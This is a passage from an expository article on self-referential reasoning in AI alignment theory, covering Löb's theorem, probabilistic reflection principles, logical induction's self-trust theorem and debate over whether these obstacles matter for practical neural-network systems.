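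DCB proves that any two solutions of a definition of this kind are equivalent. Suppose C and C′ both satisfy the definition, and let E be the sentence "for every φ, C(φ) ↔ C′(φ)".

1. Suppose that DCB proves E. By the reflection axiom, every agent believes E.
2. Since beliefs are closed under modus ponens, each agent believes C(φ) exactly when it believes C′(φ).
3. The right-hand sides of the two definitions therefore agree, so C(φ) ↔ C′(φ) for every φ, which is E.
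4. DCB has thus proved "if E is provable, then E". By Löb's theorem, it proves E.

As with the two FairBots, Löb's theorem is useful here because one can prove the reflection instance without assuming it as an axiom.

The argument does not work in KT. No agent knows 0 = 1, so if C(φ) is the sentence 0 = 1, both sides of the definition are false and KT proves them equivalent. Gorbow therefore takes the definition from DCB and reasons about it in KT.

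To get from the infinite list back to C(φ), he uses the extra principle that an agent who knows φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on also knows "for every n, φ(n)". A robot that believes exactly the theorems of a consistent F does not satisfy this principle, as Kleene's rule showed. A person might not either, since someone can know every case without knowing that there are no others. Gorbow suggests that a restricted version may be enough.

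### A reflection principle for probabilities

An agent with degrees of belief can give a paradoxical sentence an intermediate probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used this idea to find what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Although the agent's language cannot define its own truth, it can contain a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. Their reflection principle is:

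if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1,

for all numbers a and b and every sentence φ, including sentences about P. If the agent's probability for rain is 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) tests this on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent assigned the sentence 20%, it would be certain that its probability was below 30%, so it would assign the sentence 100%. If it assigned the sentence 50%, it would be certain that the sentence was false and assign it 0%. The only possibility left is 30%.

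If the agent were certain that its probability was exactly 30 per cent, it would again be certain that the sentence was false. The open interval in the principle prevents this. The agent is certain that its probability is between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, and within every smaller open interval around 30, but it is not certain of the exact value. It can assign a 30 per cent chance to its probability being very slightly below 30 per cent and a 70 per cent chance to its being very slightly above.

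Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. Their proof does not show how to compute one. Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle.

One reason is that the principle concerns what the agent knows about its probabilities, not whether they are accurate. An agent that assigned 99 per cent probability to a false claim about its plan would satisfy the principle as long as it knew that it did so. So even if the robot knows it will later be confident that its plan is safe, it cannot use the principle to infer that the plan is probably safe.

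A comment on the post describes how the principle can also fail to prevent a bad decision. Let G be the sentence "you give this sentence a probability below 10 per cent", so that the agent gives G a probability of 10 per cent. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays $5. A should be worth about $9 on average. But the principle allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B and also to think that if it chose A, G would probably be true. A then seems worth less than $5, so the agent chooses B. The Botworld robot had similar difficulty evaluating commands it was not going to choose.

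Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Campbell-Moore recommends using a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its quotation, as Gorbow later did for knowledge.

### What logical induction proves about self-trust

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, does provide a way to compute the probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) describes a reasoner that gives each sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ) on day n, while a theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of a system such as F.

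Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a market price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and if Pₙ(φ) is 0.5, anyone can buy a share from the reasoner or sell one to it for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time to compute it for day n grows at most polynomially in n. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover.

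A logical inductor can assign high probabilities to a pattern of theorems long before their proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly generate the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, but their proofs are very long. If the price of φₙ on day n stayed well below $1, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares and waiting for the proofs, so the price must approach $1.

For each n, let χₙ be the paradoxical sentence "on day n, the reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". As n grows, the probability that the reasoner gives χₙ on day n approaches 30 per cent. The reasoner also learns to estimate its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks towards zero. As with the 2013 principle, it does not learn whether a probability is just above or just below a boundary.

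If F is consistent, the reasoner learns to expect that F will not prove a contradiction within any computable number of steps. For example, its probability on day n that F will prove 0 = 1 within 2ⁿ steps approaches zero as n grows. It does not become certain of Con(F), because its probability for a sentence approaches 1 only if F proves the sentence.

A reasoner that used the system T would become nearly certain that PA contains a contradiction, because T proves that PA is inconsistent. Yet it would learn not to expect one to appear by any date that a program could specify.

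Let f(n) be some day after day n. One theorem states that the reasoner's probability for φₙ on day n is approximately the probability it expects to give φₙ on day f(n). This is weaker than trust in its later beliefs. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50 per cent might expect to learn whether φ is true and then give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability would still be 50 per cent.

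To trust its later beliefs, the reasoner should satisfy something like

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For instance, an agent should be at least 90 per cent confident that the plan is safe, conditional on its later being more than 90 per cent confident of this. This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, with provability replaced by confidence. But no good reasoner satisfies it for every sentence φ. If φ is "my later probability for this sentence will be below p", then φ is certainly false conditional on the later probability being above p.

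Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make the supposition less precise. In place of the condition "the later probability is above p", which either holds or fails, they use a weight. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less and rises steadily to 1 over a small range of width δ. Their self-trust theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · weight) ≳ p · Eₙ(weight),

where Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left approaches zero as n grows. For the paradoxical sentence, the later probability is so close to p that the weight is almost zero, and so are both sides.

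Unlike the reflection schema, this theorem gives the reasoner some general trust in its own later conclusions, including those it reaches without proof. But the guarantee is only asymptotic. Changing the reasoner's probabilities on finitely many days could not let a trader make unlimited profits, so a reasoner whose probabilities were useless for the first million days could still be a logical inductor. A robot deciding today whether to rely on its later beliefs could not tell from the theorem whether today was late enough for the guarantee to apply. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how soon these properties hold are poor. They add that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions.

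An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project had already criticised MIRI's earlier work on logical uncertainty for offering this kind of guarantee, which allowed a system to be certain of something it had not proved as long as more computation would correct the mistake. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably. Soares agreed that research on this question was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He was looking for a general theory of reasoning rather than a practical algorithm.

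### Do these obstacles affect practical AI systems?

Practical AI systems are not theorem provers, so these theories may not matter to them. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the best-known version of this objection, made in two internal reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Both reviewers expected real systems to reason probabilistically or heuristically. One added that people were unlikely ever to understand the reasoning of practical systems in such a principled way. This reviewer expected that developers would train systems to reason well and would have to test them to find out how reliable they were.

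The same reviewer thought there was room for legitimate disagreement. The work could become very relevant if developers proved strong properties of AI systems, such as never doing anything "obviously dumb", while leaving them a wide choice of actions. Logical reasoning might also be a useful analogy for whatever practical systems do. This reviewer rated the work "fairly typical" compared with other approaches to AI safety. The other reviewer rated it "less promising than usual", but thought it was the most technically impressive of the MIRI papers they knew.

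Soares agreed that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He wrote that MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". But he argued that "diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems", meaning that the method used to construct sentences like N applies to other reasoners too. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

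The prediction that he and the reviewers shared has held up. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on data, and those that produce formal proofs rely on separate programs to check them. These systems do not believe every consequence of their beliefs, so they will not derive 0 = 1 as a KD45 agent would. Anyone who can read such a system's probabilities can still ask it about Yudkowsky's 30 per cent sentence, and any confident answer will be wrong, but a wrong answer to one contrived question does little harm.

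More recent work gives Soares's side some support. The agents in Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper need no proofs, but the theorem about separate choices still required a strong assumption about how good the later choices would be. So the problem of self-trust remains even without proofs, at least for idealised agents. However, nobody seems to have used logical induction or a similar theory to find or fix a fault in a working AI system.

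The objection is weaker for specifications. Suppose a developer requires a system's beliefs to be consistent, to include all their logical consequences, and to include, for each sentence, a correct belief about whether the system believes it. The argument about stable sets shows that a system that can form the sentence N cannot meet these requirements, whether it is a theorem prover or a neural network.
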